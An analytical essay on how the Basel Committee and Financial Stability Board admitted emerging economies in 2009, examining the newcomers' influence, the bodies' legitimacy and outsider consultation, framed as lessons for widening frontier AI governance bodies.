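# What the 2009 widening of the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee teaches about widening frontier AI governance bodies

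## How the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board came to admit emerging economies

A few small groups of governments are working out how to test and limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and governments outside those groups want to join. Finance went through a similar change between March and June 2009, when two bodies that shape global financial rules, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), admitted China, India, Brazil and other large emerging economies. Until then, these countries had been subject to rules that richer countries wrote. Anyone deciding whether to widen an AI body would want to know whether the newcomers got a say, whether outsiders accepted the rules more readily, whether the work slowed down, and whether the rules got weaker or went unapplied. Judging how far the answers apply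 to AI requires understanding the financial case first.

### The two bodies before 2008

The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and bank supervisors, the public officials who check that banks are sound. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, set it up at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt disrupted currency and banking markets abroad. Its early work aimed to keep banks with branches in several countries from escaping supervision, and a 1975 agreement divided responsibility for them between home and host supervisors. In the early 1980s, during the Latin American debt crisis, members saw the big international banks running down their capital while the risks grew. According to the Basel Committee's own history, members also wanted to remove the competitive inequality that came from different national capital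 requirements. These concerns led to the Basel Capital Accord of July 1988.

The accord's central rule is a capital requirement, the minimum share of a bank's risk-weighted assets that the bank must fund with its owners' money. Assets count for more the riskier the rule-makers consider them. Suppose company loans count in full and home mortgages count at half. A bank with 60 of company loans and 80 of mortgages then has 100 of risk-weighted assets (60 plus 40). The 1988 minimum was 8%, so the owners must have at least 8 of their own money in the bank, which can borrow the other 132 from depositors and other lenders. If 5 of the company loans go bad, the owners lose 5 and the depositors lose nothing. But the bank now has 3 of capital against 95 of risk-weighted assets, about 3%, and must raise more capital or shrink. If 10 go bad, the owners lose all 8, and depositors and other lenders lose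 the other 2 unless a government steps in to cover the loss.

Bank owners tend to dislike the requirement because it limits how much business they can do on a given stake. With 8 of capital, a bank can carry 100 of risk-weighted assets under an 8% rule and 200 under a 4% rule. If one country raises its requirement alone, its banks may lose business to banks elsewhere, which is one reason for having an international rule. It is also why governments care so much about the details, including what counts as owners' money. Basel III, the reform package the Committee agreed in 2010, tightened that definition and raised the required ratios.

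The Financial Stability Forum, the FSB's predecessor, was younger than the Basel Committee and had a vaguer job. The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) created it in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, on the advice of Hans Tietmeyer, president of the German Bundesbank. Tietmeyer had noticed that the regulators of banks, securities markets and insurers each had their own international committee and that nobody was watching the system as a whole. The Forum brought those committees together with the G7's finance ministries, central banks and regulators, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. It selected twelve sets of standards that every country was supposed to adopt, but did rather little after that. Helleiner (2010), *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board*,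 notes that the Forum published no further working-group reports on particular subjects between its first year and the global financial crisis.

Both bodies were small, though the G7 had considered a wider membership for the Forum. *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (Lombardi, 2011) recounts that in 1998 the United States convened an informal group of 22 developed and developing countries, and one of its working groups proposed a very similar forum with "full inclusion of systemically important emerging markets". The G7 chose the narrow version. Tietmeyer argued that a small body could exchange views properly and get results in a reasonable time, and Andrew Crockett, the Forum's first chair, thought a homogeneous membership might work better. The G7 may also have wanted to keep control of the agenda, an explanation that *Governing Financial Stability* (Pagliari, 2013) attributes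 to the political scientist Daniel Drezner.

The narrow membership caused problems because the twelve sets of standards were largely meant for countries that had no part in writing them. Developing countries insisted that the IMF and World Bank's compliance reviews stay voluntary, and that a government could block publication of its own results. The United States also declined to take part at first. By September 2008, Helleiner reports, 126 countries had completed or begun a review, but Argentina, China, Indonesia and the United States had not.

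### Rules without legal force

Neither the Financial Stability Board nor the Basel Committee can issue binding orders. They produce soft law, meaning agreed rules without treaty force that work through peer review, reputation and national adoption. The Basel Committee's 2013 *Charter* states that its decisions have no legal force.

Specialists from the member authorities draft Basel rules in working groups, which any member may join, and estimate their effect using data from banks. The Committee then publishes the draft for comment, normally for 90 days. The members settle the final text, and for major decisions they seek the endorsement of a higher body, the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, made up of the chiefs of the same authorities. Each member then writes the text into its own law or regulation, and may set stricter rules because Basel standards are minimums. Since 2012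 members have also reviewed one another's national rules against the agreed text.

A member that agrees to a rule but never adopts it breaks no law. It risks embarrassment before its peers and perhaps the suspicion of investors, though Helleiner found mixed evidence on whether countries that adopted the standards attracted more investment. Although the 1988 accord was not legally binding, virtually every country with active international banks adopted it, including many with no seat on the Basel Committee. A seat was therefore worth having, because the rules would probably reach a country's banks whether or not its officials had helped negotiate them.

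Both bodies decide by consensus, meaning that all members must agree, without a vote or voting shares like those at the IMF. On paper this gives each member a veto, but how useful it is depends on whether an official is willing to hold out alone against colleagues whose help he or she will want on the next question. Helleiner points out that the consensus rule also protects members that ignore their commitments, since the FSB could hardly expel a country without its agreement.

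### From São Paulo to Basel

The financial crisis began in 2007 in the American mortgage market and spread through the banks of the United States and Europe, whose authorities had written the rules and had some warning. *Arbiters Amiss*, by the journalist Paul Blustein (2013), uses confidential records he obtained from the Forum to describe its meeting of March 2007. Randall Kroszner, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, told the group that the troubled segment was only 7 to 8 percent of American mortgages and that there was little sign of the trouble spreading. The summary of the meeting records no objection, and a former member recalled an atmosphere of "great defensiveness, and excessive politeness". This may be a case for a more varied membership, but nobody knows whether an official from Brasília or Beijing would have spoken up, and Blustein doubts that the larger body has changed in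 this respect.

In October 2007 the G7 asked the Forum to plan the regulatory response, and by April 2008 it had 67 recommendations ready. The Forum's membership became a question that autumn, when the administration of George W. Bush invited the leaders of the G20 to a summit on the crisis. Since 1999 the G20 had been a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors from large economies, rich and emerging, chosen with some attention to regional balance. Its ministers met in São Paulo on 9 November 2008, under Brazil's chairmanship. They traced the crisis partly to poor regulation "in some advanced countries" and agreed that the Forum "must expand to a broader membership of emerging economies" (G20, 2008). Four days later the Forum's chair, Mario Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy, strongly supported the call (The Global Treasurer, *Financial Stability Forum Chairman Supports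 the G20 Call*, 2008).

The G20 leaders met in Washington on 15 November. In their *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008), they repeated the ministers' demand and added the word "urgently". They listed the Forum's expansion among the actions due by 31 March 2009 and told the other major standard-setting bodies (international groups of national authorities that agree rules for each member to adopt) to review their membership promptly.

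Both bodies met that deadline in the same week. The Basel Committee met on 10 and 11 March and invited seven countries. The Forum met in London on 11 and 12 March and invited eleven, along with Spain and the European Commission. Both announced the invitations on 13 March. At the London summit in April, the G20 leaders re-established the Forum as the FSB, with a wider mandate and a charter. On 10 June the Basel Committee (2009) invited seven more jurisdictions.

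| | Basel Committee | Forum, then FSB |
|---|---|---|
| Members before 2009 | Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |
| Entrants, March 2009 | Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico, Russia | Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Korea, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey; also Spain and the European Commission |
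| Entrants, June 2009 | Argentina, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey | none |

The Basel Committee went from 13 jurisdictions to 20 and then to 27, and the Forum from 12 to 24 plus the Commission. The Committee widened again in 2014 and now has 28. Among the new members, Australia, Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore were already rich. The Committee's other ten entrants are what people in finance usually call emerging economies, though Saudi Arabia's income is high for that group.

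The new members were mostly chosen from the G20's membership list. That list had been drawn up ten years earlier for another purpose, mainly by the size of economies. The Basel Committee now judges candidates by how important their banking sectors are to international financial stability, and a country can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. Hong Kong and Singapore, which are large financial centres but not G20 members, were admitted on grounds closer to the banking criterion.

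### Why the incumbents agreed

It was not obvious that the existing members would respond to the financial crisis by admitting emerging economies. The crisis had discredited the American and British approach to regulation on which many of the international standards rested, and Helleiner recalls that many analysts expected the standards to weaken and regulation to split along national and regional lines.

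The demand for wider membership came from the emerging economies, which according to Pagliari used the Washington summit to voice their discontent. They had complained for years, but by late 2008 the rich countries needed them. Blustein describes how IMF staff had prepared a report accusing China of keeping its currency fundamentally out of line, a charge the United States had long wanted made. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September, the IMF held the report back and the Americans lost interest, because they needed China's help in calming the markets. That episode concerned exchange rates, not committee seats, so it shows only China's bargaining position at the time. World Politics Review's *The Global South and Financial Governance* likewise concludes that the advanced economies had to recognise that they could no longer manage the world economy by themselves.

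Helleiner's own explanation is reciprocity. American politicians were under heavy pressure to tighten the rules on their banks, but tightening them alone would have driven business away from those banks, so they wanted other countries bound too. Timothy Geithner, the US Treasury secretary, described the strategy in September 2009 as getting countries to "commit to a level playing field" and then hold one another to it. The emerging economies, in turn, wanted tighter regulation of American and British banks. In 1997 and 1998 the G7 had worried about harm from badly regulated banks in Asia. Now the harm came from New York and London, and international standards were a way to gain some influence over the regulators there.

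Helleiner wrote in 2010 without records of the negotiations, relying on officials' public statements and on what their interests would suggest. Still, his account explains why the new seats came with duties, which the need for crisis help does not. Membership of the old Forum had carried no duties. Under the terms the FSB (2009) announced on the day of the London summit, members commit to implementing international financial standards and undergoing regular peer reviews, in which other members examine their rules and supervision. The entrants accepted these obligations in return for a say, and the incumbents, including the United States, took on the same ones.

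The Committee's official reasons were blander. Nout Wellink, its chairman and the president of the Dutch central bank, said in March 2009 that a larger membership would help it strengthen regulatory practices worldwide, and the June announcement added that it would help carry out the necessary reforms. Two years later, in *Basel III* (Wellink 2011), he credited the expansion with bringing in expertise and new perspectives and with reinforcing the Committee's legitimacy as a global body. A chairman could be expected to say this, but giving more governments a seat also made it easier to persuade those whose countries had not caused the crisis that their banks needed new rules. In Seoul in September 2010, Wellink answered commentators who questioned that need by saying that the downturn had hurt everyone and that the next crisis could start anywhere (Wellink 2010, *Fundamentally strengthening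 the regulatory framework for banks*).

*Basel Committee extends membership to G-20*, a trade press article from June 2009, offers another reading, that the expansion was partly "a defensive step" to keep the G20 and the new FSB from leaving the Committee behind. This is one journalist's inference, but the timing fits. By April all the G20 countries had places in the FSB, which was to take part in reviews of the standard-setting bodies' work. If the Committee had stayed at 20 members, Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey would have been helping to review the work of a committee that did not admit them.

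### What stayed as it was

Much about the two bodies stayed the same. Both kept their secretariats in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. The FSB's staff was more than twice the size of the old Forum's but still only about twenty people, most of them on short loan from member central banks or the Bank for International Settlements. The consensus rule stayed, though many more people now had to agree. Wellink continued to chair the Committee and Draghi the FSB, where Mark Carney of the Bank of Canada succeeded him in 2011. Officials from developed countries were the first chairs of the FSB's steering committee and its three standing committees, which Helleiner found discouraging. Some years later, according to Fair Observer's *Global Financial Authorities*, only one global financial authority had a chief executive from the emerging world.

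The agenda also stayed the same, which may matter more than the chairs. The programme the G20 leaders adopted in November 2008 closely followed the plan the Forum had drawn up by April 2008, before any entrant had a seat. Wellink said in 2011 that the Committee had begun work on several central elements of Basel III before the crisis, including the definition of capital and the supervision of banks' liquidity (their ability to pay what they owe on time). The list of subjects was largely set when the entrants joined, though they could still argue over the numbers and the exceptions.

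To judge what the widening did, we need to separate five things. Influence is whether a member changes the text of a rule, rather than just being present while others write it. Legitimacy is whether those who have to live with a rule accept the body's right to make it. Speed is the time from taking up a problem to agreeing a rule. Stringency is how much the rule demands of the firms it covers, and it can be lost through dilution, when a proposal is weakened, delayed or dropped between first draft and final text. Implementation is whether members put the rule into national law and then apply it. A change can improve one of these without improving the others. A body can gain legitimacy by admitting countries that never influence anything, and a capital requirement of 8% that 27 members apply may protect depositors better or worse than one of 12% that ten apply, depending on where the riskiest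 banks are.

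## What a seat gave the new members

From 2009, officials from China, India, Brazil and the other new members could take part in the meetings where global financial rules took shape. Both bodies negotiate in private, so it is hard to establish what they changed. The fullest attempt is *Emerging Countries in Global Financial Standard Setting* by the political scientist Andrew Walter (2019). It draws on public documents and on off-the-record conversations with current and former senior officials from rich and emerging G20 countries, held between February and May 2019. Walter concluded that most of the emerging members had limited influence over the rules. He thinks many accepted this because membership had other benefits, above all the chance to learn from more experienced regulators.

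Walter counts nine emerging members: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, South Africa and Turkey. He leaves out Saudi Arabia because its income per person is too high. Interviews like his are good evidence of how officials felt about their seats but weaker evidence of whether they changed any rules. The only interview cities he names are Beijing and Jakarta, and several of his points rest on interviews in a single unnamed country. For India he relies mainly on officials' public statements.

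### Why most had little say

With some exceptions, officials and bankers from the emerging economies engaged little with the Basel Committee's work in the years after 2009, partly because they were short of specialists and data. A member that wants to change a draft needs somebody in the working group who knows the subject and has figures to support the change. For example, an official could argue for a lower risk weight on loans to small firms by showing that such loans rarely went bad in their country. Regulators from one emerging member told Walter that they had too little detailed data on individual banks to take a full part in some technical discussions.

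Members also had many groups to follow. In 2019 the Committee's policy group had 12 working groups and task forces under it, and its supervision group had eight. The Committee does not publish who leads or sits on them. Some officials said their authorities had nobody on groups discussing matters important to emerging economies.

Banks in the emerging economies did not lobby much over the Committee's proposals. Large American and European banks did, and they gave their home supervisors data and arguments that a supervisor in Jakarta or Pretoria had to produce alone. Walter suggests that Indian officials may be more critical of Basel than Chinese officials partly because Indian banks do more of their business at home.

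Regulators from the rich countries had known one another for years, and their network continued to set the agenda. Officials can stay in this network for a long time, so they know whom to call before a meeting. According to the FSB, Tiff Macklem chaired its committee on standards implementation from 2009 to 2013, when he was second in command at the Bank of Canada. He is now the bank's governor, and he chairs both the FSB's committee on vulnerabilities and the group of governors and supervisors that oversees the Basel Committee.

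Indian officials have complained about this most openly. Duvvuri Subbarao, who ran India's central bank from 2008 to 2013, wrote in 2017 that the advanced economies typically made a deal among themselves and brought it to the formal meeting almost settled. Emerging markets, he wrote, "have a vote but not a voice". (He was speaking loosely, since neither body votes.) India had argued in the Basel Committee that the higher capital ratios planned for Basel III would hurt growth in emerging economies. S. S. Mundra, a deputy governor of the central bank, gave another example in 2014. Emerging economies worried about how they would be affected by a requirement that the largest global banks have, on top of their capital, debts that can absorb losses if the bank fails. Most of the advanced members did not share the worry.

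Another deputy governor, N. S. Vishwanathan, disagreed. In 2017 he said that things were slowly changing and that the emerging economies' views were "being heard to an extent". It is hard to know whom to believe. A retired governor is free to complain but may want to explain away his defeats. A serving official may keep quiet because, as Walter points out, a regulator who tells the public that Basel ignores India will find it harder to cite Basel against his own government. Subbarao did complain while in office, at a conference in Mumbai in November 2011. Yet the Reserve Bank later set capital requirements for Indian banks slightly above the Basel minimum, which seems inconsistent with the argument that the minimum was already too high for a country like India.

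Indonesia has much less weight than China, but its officials were generally positive about their influence on the issues that concerned them, such as how the Committee set risk weights.

### Blocking a rule and proposing one

Walter describes two occasions when emerging members helped decide what the Basel Committee did. The earlier one concerned trade finance. When a furniture maker in Indonesia sells to a shop in Germany, the shop's bank may promise to pay once the goods have shipped. The bank has lent nothing yet, but it has taken on a risk, so the capital rules count the promise as a fraction of a loan. With an 8% capital requirement and a promise of 100, the bank's owners must put up 1.6 if the promise counts at 20%, and 8 if it counts in full. At the higher figure, the bank will charge the traders more or make fewer promises.

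Between 2009 and 2011, emerging members objected that the Committee's new proposals would make trade finance more expensive and harder to get. The large development banks and the Committee's European members raised the same worry. The Committee then settled the issue in a way that met the emerging members' concerns, and Walter thinks this shared position helped.

The other case concerned banks' loans to governments. The Basel rules allow a national authority to set a risk weight of zero on its banks' loans to their own government in its own currency. A bank can therefore hold any amount of this debt with no capital behind it, although governments do sometimes default. After the crisis the Committee considered ending the zero weight. At a weight of 20%, a bank with 500 of government bonds would need 8 of capital, and governments would probably have had to pay more to borrow. Several members,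 some rich and some emerging economies, opposed the change. In December 2017 the Committee acknowledged that it had no consensus, and the zero weight stayed. The same month Wimboh Santoso, the head of Indonesia's financial regulator, discussed his government's intention to keep it and said that the regulator would "always prioritize national interests".

In both cases the emerging members were resisting something, which the consensus rule makes easier. If enough of them refuse to agree, the proposal stops and the existing text stands. Walter describes this as a degree of collective veto power, which emerging members have even though most of them cannot shape the agenda on their own. A veto is most useful to a member that likes the existing rules. It does little for a member that wants a new rule, because someone has to get the subject onto the agenda, a working group has to draft a text,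 and everyone else has to accept it.

Government bonds show the difference between blocking a rule and getting a new one. In many emerging economies, the local subsidiaries of global banks use their own models to assess the host government's bonds, and these models assign a risk weight above zero. Where foreign banks hold a large share of the market, this can raise the government's borrowing costs. Blocking the 2017 proposal did not change that. Fixing it would take a new rule, which the supervisors in the banks' home countries would have to agree to.

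India could in theory have blocked Basel III's higher ratios too, since the old ones would then have stayed in place. But it would have had to defy a programme that the G20 leaders, including India's own, had adopted. It also had no existing group of allies to join, because the main dispute over Basel III was between the United States and Europe.

Neither case shows what would have happened if the emerging economies had stayed outside. Some incumbents opposed both proposals and might have won by themselves. The cases do show that the newcomers could add weight to one side of an argument among the incumbents. Walter gives no example of emerging members defeating a united group of rich ones. The emerging members also gained from at least one change, though there is no sign that they brought it about. After the crisis, the Committee limited banks' use of their own models to calculate risk and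 relied more on its standard weights, which suited countries with simpler financial systems.

### The other benefits of belonging

Officials stressed learning more than any other benefit. Officials in Indonesia told Walter that some subjects in the working groups went well beyond their country's needs at the time, but that following the discussions showed them what was coming. One such subject was central counterparties, firms that stand between the buyer and seller of a derivative to protect each if the other fails. Advanced countries came to rely on them much more after 2009.

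Indonesian officials also said they had learned from peer review. The FSB reviewed Indonesia in 2014, while bank supervision was moving from the central bank to a new agency, and the officials said the review helped shape the handover. Walter collected remarks from the replies of all nine emerging members' authorities to the Basel Committee's reviews of their capital rules. Most are appreciative, though he notes that some authorities disputed particular criticisms. The authorities wrote these replies for publication, so the courtesy is weak evidence that they valued the reviews. Some of them, including India's, South Africa's and Turkey's, also reported changing their rules because of the reviews, which is stronger evidence.

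A seat also let officials watch what was happening elsewhere. The IMF, whose job included spotting financial dangers, had missed those behind the 2008 crisis. Finance officials told Walter that the discussions in Basel gave them another view of the biggest financial systems. This is especially useful to a country like Mexico, where foreign-owned banks dominate and decisions by supervisors abroad can change how much credit is available at home.

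It is easier to exaggerate how much a seat helped reformers in domestic arguments. A regulator who wants stricter rules can tell the finance minister that Basel requires them, and some regulators said membership had strengthened their position through peer pressure. Walter finds it difficult to say by how much. Reformers in Malaysia, Taiwan and Thailand used the Basel standards in the same way without a seat, and Chinese agencies translated Basel texts directly into Chinese rules well before 2009.

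Status is even harder to pin down. Members are formally equal, and officials enjoyed that. In 2016 Indonesia's regulator told the public that its capital rules had received the same grade as the United States' and a higher grade than the European Union's. But finance ministry officials in the more vulnerable emerging economies doubted that investors paid much attention.

Members with so little influence may also have seemed content because they could adapt Basel rules at home and so had less reason to fight over them in Basel. Walter accepts this as part of the explanation. The rules are soft law, and the 2017 text of Basel III leaves matters to national discretion in 22 places. This probably explains some of the members' contentment, but it cannot explain why they valued their seats, because countries outside the Committee have the same freedom.

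If the main benefit of a seat is the company of more experienced regulators, members have a reason not to let in many others. Walter asked officials from the emerging members whether neighbouring countries still outside should join. They usually preferred to keep the existing membership, with regional consultative groups for everyone else. The FSB set up six of these groups in 2011 to connect members with non-members, and some officials admitted that the communication was too one-way. Some officials supported temporary, rotating seats for outsiders, as on the UN Security Council, but within ten years of joining, many of the new members had come to share the incumbents' interest in keeping the membership small.

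Governments can also lose these benefits. Russia's central bank credited its Basel work with helping to protect the country's financial sector from cyberattacks. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts both bodies, has since suspended the Russian central bank's access to its meetings, according to the Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* page.

### China's attempt to shape the rules

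As a country catches up with its teachers, learning should matter less to it and influence should matter more. China has gone furthest in this direction. Walter, adapting a suggestion by Zheng Liansheng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, divides its relations with Basel into stages. From the early 1990s to the early 2000s, Chinese regulators mostly copied international standards. Between 2004 and 2015, reformers used the standards to push through changes at home. Since 2016, regulators have adapted them more freely to Chinese conditions and in some respects gone beyond Basel III's requirements.

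China's ambitions grew after it became a member. In September 2009 the official *People's Daily* wrote that membership had increased China's "discourse power", roughly its ability to get others to adopt its positions. In 2016 the newspaper conceded that China's financial industry had mainly followed other countries' standards, and it called for China to do more to set them. Zhou Xiaochuan, then governor of the central bank, said in 2017 that there was "still a long way to go" before China played a more significant role in rule-making.

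The effects of membership are harder to find than the new members' ambitions. In 2019 the FSB changed the term it used in its annual survey of lending outside banks from "shadow banking" to "non-bank financial intermediation". China had wanted the new name, and Walter thinks its efforts may have succeeded. Chinese regulators also hoped their rules for insurers would influence the separate international body for insurance standards, though Walter does not show that they did. Other participants told him that China's influence in Basel had grown since 2009 but did not yet match that of the United States or the major European members. He documents no Basel rule whose text changed because China alone wanted it.

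More recent evidence is thin and mostly concerns who attends and who holds which post. The FSB held its November 2026 Plenary, the meeting of all its members, together with a forum for emerging and developing economies. The Chinese business news service Yicai reported in *财政部副部长廖岷出席金融稳定理事会全体会议* (2026) that China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, told the meeting that emerging financial systems had been steady but were more exposed to shocks from outside markets. He also met the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England. Yicai reported that Liao was to become a deputy managing director of the IMF on 1 December, the fourth Chinese official to get such a post.

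China has nothing comparable at the two Basel bodies. No official from mainland China is listed as heading any of their main committees, either in Walter's list for 2019 or in the bodies' own lists for 2026. Arthur Yuen of Hong Kong co-chairs the group that writes the Basel standards, but Hong Kong's monetary authority has its own seat on the Committee and oversees an established financial centre, so his post can't safely be counted as Beijing's.

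### Extra seats and who holds the chairs

The FSB itself concluded that the emerging economies needed a stronger voice, and in 2014 it finished a review of how it allocated seats. Some jurisdictions had several seats in the Plenary, which makes all the FSB's decisions, while Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey had one each. The FSB gave each of the five a second seat. It also promised to involve more non-member authorities in its committees and invited the non-member co-chairs of the regional groups to attend the Plenary.

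A second seat puts another official in the meetings and gives another national agency a stake in the work, though it adds no votes under a consensus rule. Central Banking's *FSB adds new emerging market members* lists the agencies that took the new seats: the finance ministries of Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, and the South African central bank. A finance ministry that has heard the discussion may be quicker to support the rules at home, or better placed to object before they are final.

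The Plenary now has 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions and 14 from international bodies, according to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* page. A smaller Steering Committee prepares its meetings and guides the work between them. In July 2026 the FSB's *Members of the Steering Committee* page listed Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. It also listed Russia, whose authorities had agreed not to attend FSB meetings. Argentina, Indonesia and Turkey, three of the five countries that gained a second Plenary seat, had no place on the committee. The United States had three officials on it and China had one.

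No one from the countries that joined in 2009 has chaired either body. The Basel Committee has had eleven chairs since 1974, all from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Spain or Sweden. The latest, Swedish central bank governor Erik Thedéen, took over from a Spaniard in June 2024 (Basel Committee, 2024). The FSB's chairs have been an Italian, a Canadian, an American, a Dutchman and now Bailey. In March 2026 the Basel Committee chose Ben Gully, a Canadian regulator, to run its secretariat.

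Emerging economies did better for a while in the posts one level down. The FSB named Agustín Carstens, the governor of Mexico's central bank, to chair its committee on vulnerabilities (WatersTechnology, *FSB Names Three Subcommittee Leaders*). Carstens later became general manager of the Bank for International Settlements. The FSB also named Alexandre Tombini of Brazil to chair its budget committee for a term ending in April 2018 (WatersTechnology, *FSB Names Tombini to Chair Budget Committee*). Lesetja Kganyago of South Africa led the committee on standards implementation, which runs the peer reviews. Fahad Almubarak, the Saudi central bank governor, took it over in October 2021 (announcement carried by Mondo Visione, a financial news site).

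The table compares where the chairs and co-chairs came from in 2019, based on Walter's list, and in 2026, based on the two bodies' own lists. The Basel Committee renamed some of its groups between those years.

| Post | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee, chair | Spain | Sweden |
| Basel group that writes standards | United States | Hong Kong, United Kingdom |
| Basel group on supervision | Hong Kong | France, Canada |
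| Basel group on system-wide risks | United States, European Central Bank | European Central Bank, Mexico |
| Basel group for non-members | Basel Committee secretariat, Dubai | South Africa, an association of supervisors from smaller financial centres |
| FSB, chair | United States | United Kingdom |
| FSB committee on vulnerabilities | Netherlands | Canada |
| FSB committee on regulatory cooperation | Hong Kong | United States |
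| FSB committee on standards implementation | South Africa | Japan |

The emerging economies now hold more chairs at the Basel Committee than they used to, with Mexico and South Africa each co-chairing a group, but fewer at the FSB, where they lead none of the committees in the table. The FSB's budget committee, which is not in the table, has a Swiss chair. These posts rotate, so a single year may not be representative, and a chair who must find consensus cannot simply impose an agenda. But officials from several emerging members told Walter that they wanted more of these posts.

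In August 2026 the FSB gave Ayman Al-Sayari, the current governor of the Saudi central bank, the new title of Regional Engagement Chair. He will spend two years advising the FSB's chair and Plenary on how to make better use of the regional groups for non-member countries (FSB, 2026).

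## Whether wider membership made the two bodies more legitimate

Most of the new members gained more learning and status than influence from their seats. Even so, they and others affected by the two bodies' rules may have come to see the bodies as more legitimate, that is, to accept the bodies' right to make those rules.

People accept a body's right to set rules for different reasons. They may care about who takes part, how the body decides (for instance, whether it publishes drafts and answers objections), or only whether the rules work. By 2008 the old Financial Stability Forum had failed on two of these counts. Most of the countries meant to follow its standards had no part in it, and the standards had not prevented the crisis. Admitting new members directly addresses the lack of participation. It helps with the other two only if the newcomers change how the body works or what it produces,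 and there is little sign that they did.

The answer also depends on whom one asks. A Brazilian central banker, a Kenyan supervisor and a member of the US Congress can disagree about whether anybody had the right to make a given capital rule. The evidence of their views is mostly indirect and comes from what governments and critics have said and done.

### The new members

Before 2009, developing countries already had a detailed case against the Basel Committee. Alexander (2003), in *The Basel Committee and Global Governance*, set it out for the G24, a group of developing countries that coordinates on IMF and World Bank issues. He granted that the Committee may once have suited the ten rich countries that created it, but its rules now reached well beyond them. He argued that a body so unaccountable to the people it regulated would also write worse rules. Even Barr and Miller (2006), who largely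 defended the Committee in *Global Administrative Law*, acknowledged that its work could look like regulatory "imperialism".

There was some talk of alternatives before 2009. Asian central banks suggested forming their own body during the negotiations on Basel II, the capital rules that preceded Basel III. An expert group from emerging markets published a report in 2001, but it had little effect. Since 2009, none of the entrants has left either body, and no rival standard-setting body has formed. The closest thing to a breakaway that Helleiner could identify in 2010 was a forum of derivatives regulators, set up in September 2009, that included only officials from developed countries.

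Staying on the Basel Committee, however, is weak evidence that a member considers it legitimate, because leaving would not remove the pressure to follow its standards. If Indonesia left, its banks would still have to meet Basel standards to do business in the main financial centres, and the IMF would still treat the standards as a sign of sound policy. Barr and Miller describe both pressures. Indonesia would still face them but would lose its say in the standards. A government could therefore keep its seat even if it thought the Committee had no right to make rules.

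The absence of a rival to either body is slightly better evidence of legitimacy. China and other emerging economies can build institutions when they want to, as they did in the 2010s when they founded new development banks alongside the World Bank. But a rival capital standard would be harder to establish, because it would be of little use until regulators in London and New York accepted it, while a development bank can start lending with a few members' money.

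Stronger evidence is that the entrants accepted reviews as members that many developing countries had resisted as outsiders. Argentina, China and Indonesia had all stayed out of the voluntary IMF and World Bank reviews before the crisis. Helleiner reports that in January 2010 the FSB's members agreed to undergo a review every five years and publish the detailed results. The entrants could have refused, because the FSB decides by consensus. They may have agreed because the crisis was fresh, or because the United States, which had also avoided the reviews, was now bound by the same terms. Either way, they treated the reviews as part of an arrangement they belonged to.

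Indian officials' complaints also support this. When Duvvuri Subbarao objected that emerging economies had no voice in Basel, he did not dispute that the Basel Committee should exist. But none of this evidence shows whether officials accepted the bodies' right to make rules or only valued the benefits of membership, such as the learning and contacts that officials described to Andrew Walter. Officials who lost those benefits might become much less loyal.

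### The countries still outside

Most of the world's countries got no seat in 2009. The FSB involves them mainly through its six Regional Consultative Groups, which reach about 70 jurisdictions beyond its membership. Each group has one co-chair from a member and one from a non-member, and normally meets twice a year to discuss the FSB's current and planned work and weaknesses in the region's financial systems. Helleiner (2013), in *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013*, reports that the groups also see some Plenary papers before publication and send recommendations to the FSB.

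The groups cannot decide anything. Under the charter as the Financial Stability Board (2012) revised it, the Plenary decides even whether to admit a new member, and the groups' non-member co-chairs attend the Plenary only as observers. According to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Procedural Guidelines*, the members also approve the framework under which the groups operate. One of the groups' tasks under the charter is to promote the implementation of international policies in their regions, so they pass on the members' decisions as well as bringing opinions to the FSB. Helleiner proposed that the FSB should at least have to reply to the groups' recommendations.

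A 2020 FSB review, led jointly by officials from Canada and Botswana, found that members and non-members both valued the groups. As a result of the review, the FSB agreed to involve outsiders early, for example through working groups and surveys, and to hold a forum for emerging and developing economies every year. The forum had last met in 2017. These changes suggest that early involvement and regular meetings had been missing.

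The regional groups' coverage is also uneven. The Financial Stability Board's *Regional Consultative Groups (RCGs)* lists eight FSB members among the 17 jurisdictions in the Asian group, but only one, South Africa, in the sub-Saharan group. Bangladesh and Ethiopia, each with more than 100 million people, are in no group.

The Basel Committee has a single body for the same purpose, the Basel Consultative Group, which discusses new proposals with outsiders early on. The Committee lists 32 countries in the group that have no seat on the Committee, including Chile, Nigeria and Vietnam, and 16 that do. Regional associations of supervisors, the IMF and the World Bank also take part. This group cannot make decisions either.

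The Basel Committee already consulted non-members before 2009. Alexander mentions a liaison group for supervisors outside the G10, and seminars and consultations with regulators from over 100 countries before Basel II. The 2009 widening mainly changed which countries made the decisions and which ones the Committee consulted. Critics argue that it turned some rule-takers into rule-makers but kept the division between the two groups.

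Within a year of widening its membership, the FSB began to put pressure on jurisdictions that were still outside it. In February 2010 it drew up a first list of jurisdictions to examine for weak cooperation with foreign supervisors. It opened talks with them and warned that it might publish the names of those that did not improve. Some of the governments behind this warning had been outsiders a year earlier. Helleiner thought the FSB had limited the likely resentment by choosing only a few jurisdictions and holding them to broad principles. He expected a political backlash if it tried to enforce detailed rules worldwide.

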